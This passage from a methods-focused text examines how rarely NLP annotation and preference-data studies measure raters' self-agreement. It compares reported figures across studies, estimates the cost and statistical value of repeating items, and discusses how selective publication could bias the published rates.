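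In 2022 the field's main conferences introduced a checklist that asks authors about their data and annotation. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that reporting didn't increase substantially afterwards, and the earlier upward trend flattened. Their list of details every paper should report doesn't include self-agreement.

Papers that introduce datasets report agreement between raters somewhat more often. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, examined 591 such papers. Of the 298 that used human annotators, 52% reported agreement between annotators and 9% used control questions with known answers. The sample favours popular datasets from leading venues, so these percentages are probably higher than those for dataset papers in general.

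Klie and colleagues say one aim of good annotation is stability, which means that people label similar cases the same way early and late in a project. They say carelessness, tiredness and learning through practice can all cause instability. But their tally of quality checks doesn't include showing an annotator the same item again, which is the most direct test of stability.

Their own coding shows how easily researchers can skip this check. One author coded all the papers, which took more than 100 hours, so agreement between coders couldn't be measured. The same author later went through the papers again, but to correct the first codes and apply the final categories. Recoding even 50 papers without looking at the first codes would have given a self-agreement rate.

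A team may have checked self-agreement even if it published no figure. Kunilovskaya and colleagues make this point about every detail in their audit. A company may repeat some pairs to monitor its raters and never publish the results, as the translation organizers published none once they used repeats only for screening.

### Self-agreement in studies of preferences

The table compares five studies that collected people's choices between texts. Self-agreement checks are less common than the table suggests, because it includes both known retests of raters on assistant responses. *PrivacyAlign* is a dataset of choices between responses from AI agents that handle personal information.

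| Study | Agreement between raters | Self-agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | 46%, choosing from four summaries | No test described |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | 72% | No test described |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | 82% | 94% |
| *PrivacyAlign* (2026) | 78% (kappa 0.61) | Not in the summary of the dataset |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 2026 | None, because participants judged answers to their own queries | 68% |

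Readers can calculate self-agreement from published data only if the data show which judgments came from the same person and some of those judgments are repeats. Timestamps would also help. PRISM and PluriHarms, the datasets in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, both link ratings to individuals, but only PRISM contains repeats, so readers can't calculate self-agreement for PluriHarms.

Ghafouri and colleagues note that more widely used preference datasets lack repeated items or information about timing, because the same person rarely rates the same output twice. Adding rater identifiers would therefore not be enough to measure self-agreement.

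### Why researchers rarely show a pair twice

Researchers with a fixed budget usually spend it on something other than having a rater judge the same item twice. Klie and colleagues advise weighing the cost of extra checks against the value of labeling more items. When researchers do pay for several judgments of one item, they tend to ask different people. *PrivacyAlign* has 3,516 sets of annotations for 1,350 response pairs, so at least 2,166 of the sets are for a pair that someone else had already judged.

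This choice makes good statistical sense if the goal is to estimate what people in general prefer, because a second person's judgment reduces the variance more than a repeat by the first person. Suppose opinion on a pair is evenly divided and each answer counts as +1 or −1, as in the first section. A single judgment then has a variance of 1. If two different people judge the pair, the average of their judgments has a variance of 0.5. If one person judges it twice and people repeat their answers 82% of the time, the two judgments have a correlation of 0.64 and their average has a variance of (1 + 0.64)/2 = 0.82.

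Having raters judge the same pair twice is worthwhile only for researchers who want to know how consistent their raters are, and many never check. Abercrombie and colleagues observe that leaving out self-agreement amounts to assuming that it is 100%. Agreement between raters, by contrast, has been a standard sign of data quality in the field since the 1990s.

Besides costing money, a retest in a later session requires a way to contact the same people again. Some platforms also make it difficult to assign repeats, as Bentivogli and colleagues found.

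Expert time is also expensive. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimate that coding 72 tasks by hand cost about €6,300 in staff time, or roughly €88 per task. That covers at least two annotators per task and the time spent discussing their differences. If having one person repeat a task cost half as much, 100 repeats would add about €4,400.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that full testing is expensive but argue that even a small set of repeated items is informative. They do not specify how small the set can be.

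### What 1,000 repeats would buy

Suppose a study can pay for 10,000 comparisons of responses from the same two systems, each taking two minutes. At $14 an hour, the rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, each comparison costs about 47 cents and the total is $4,667, before any platform fees. If 10% of the comparisons are repeats, the repeats cost $467, and the study covers 9,000 different pairs instead of 10,000.

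The table shows what the study gains and loses when different shares of its judgments are repeats. It assumes that raters give the same answer on 75% of repeated pairs on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points across raters. The last column uses Lee's rule of thumb for the number of judgments needed to detect that one system is ahead.

| Repeats | Pay for repeats | 95% margin of error for self-agreement | Smallest detectable lead over an even split |
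|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | No estimate | 1.62 points |
| 100 (1%) | $47 | ±8.5 points | 1.63 points |
| 500 (5%) | $233 | ±4.6 points | 1.66 points |
| 1,000 (10%) | $467 | ±3.9 points | 1.71 points |
| 2,000 (20%) | $933 | ±3.4 points | 1.81 points |

With 10% repeats, the study could still detect nearly as small a lead as before, and it could estimate its raters' self-agreement to within about four points. Most of the benefit comes from the first 500 repeats. After that, the extra repeats come from the same raters, so they add little information about how other raters behave.

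The number of raters therefore matters as much as the number of repeats. If 20 raters each judged 50 repeated pairs, the total number of repeats would still be 1,000, but the margin of error would grow to ±7.0 points. Dropout would also widen the margin, to ±4.9 points if only 50 of the 100 raters returned for a second session and each judged 20 repeats.

A sample of 1,000 would also help show whether people repeat strong preferences more often than weak ones, which the three-day retest was too small to determine. If 43% of the preferences were strong, as in that study's main dataset, 1,000 repeats would include about 430 strong and 570 weak preferences, well above the 150 of each needed to detect a 15-point difference.

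With the same budget, ten repeats per rater leave a margin of error of about ±27 points on each rater's self-agreement rate, which is too wide to tell a careful rater from a careless one.

### How selective publication could bias the known rates

A team that finds low self-agreement has a reason to leave it out, because the figure casts doubt on the rest of its data. No known study has measured how often this happens, but an example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose many teams each retest 75 pairs, and every team's true self-agreement rate is 75%. Chance alone would give their results a standard deviation of 5 points. If only the teams with results above 75% published, the average published rate would be 79%. If each team retested 400 pairs instead, chance would matter less and the published average would be about 77%.

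Larger samples help much less if the true rates differ between tasks. Suppose the true rates average 75% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and teams again publish only results above 75%. The published average would be about 84% with 75 repeats per team and 83% with 400. Most of the excess over 75% would come from leaving out the difficult tasks.

Published self-agreement rates could be too high even if nobody withheld results, because teams that plan a retest may also write clearer instructions and choose raters more carefully than other teams. Their figures may therefore not apply to ordinary preference data.

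Some researchers instead have an incentive to report low self-agreement. A low rate supports a paper's case against the quality of human ratings, and it can justify a decision about the data, as when *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excludes weak preferences. Low rates are therefore published too, and it is unclear whether the published rates are too high or too low overall.

Researchers can look for selective publication by checking whether small studies report higher rates than large ones. The two retests of assistant responses are too few, and their tasks too different, for this check to be informative, though the larger study did report the higher rate. The translation rankings are less open to selective publication because the organizers published their figures every year, including the low ones.

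Researchers can also choose how to count agreement, such as which rule to use for ties, after seeing the results. They could then report the highest figure without leaving anything out. Klie and colleagues recommend publishing each annotator's individual labels as well as the final ones. If teams published both judgments of every repeated pair, readers could apply whichever rule they preferred.
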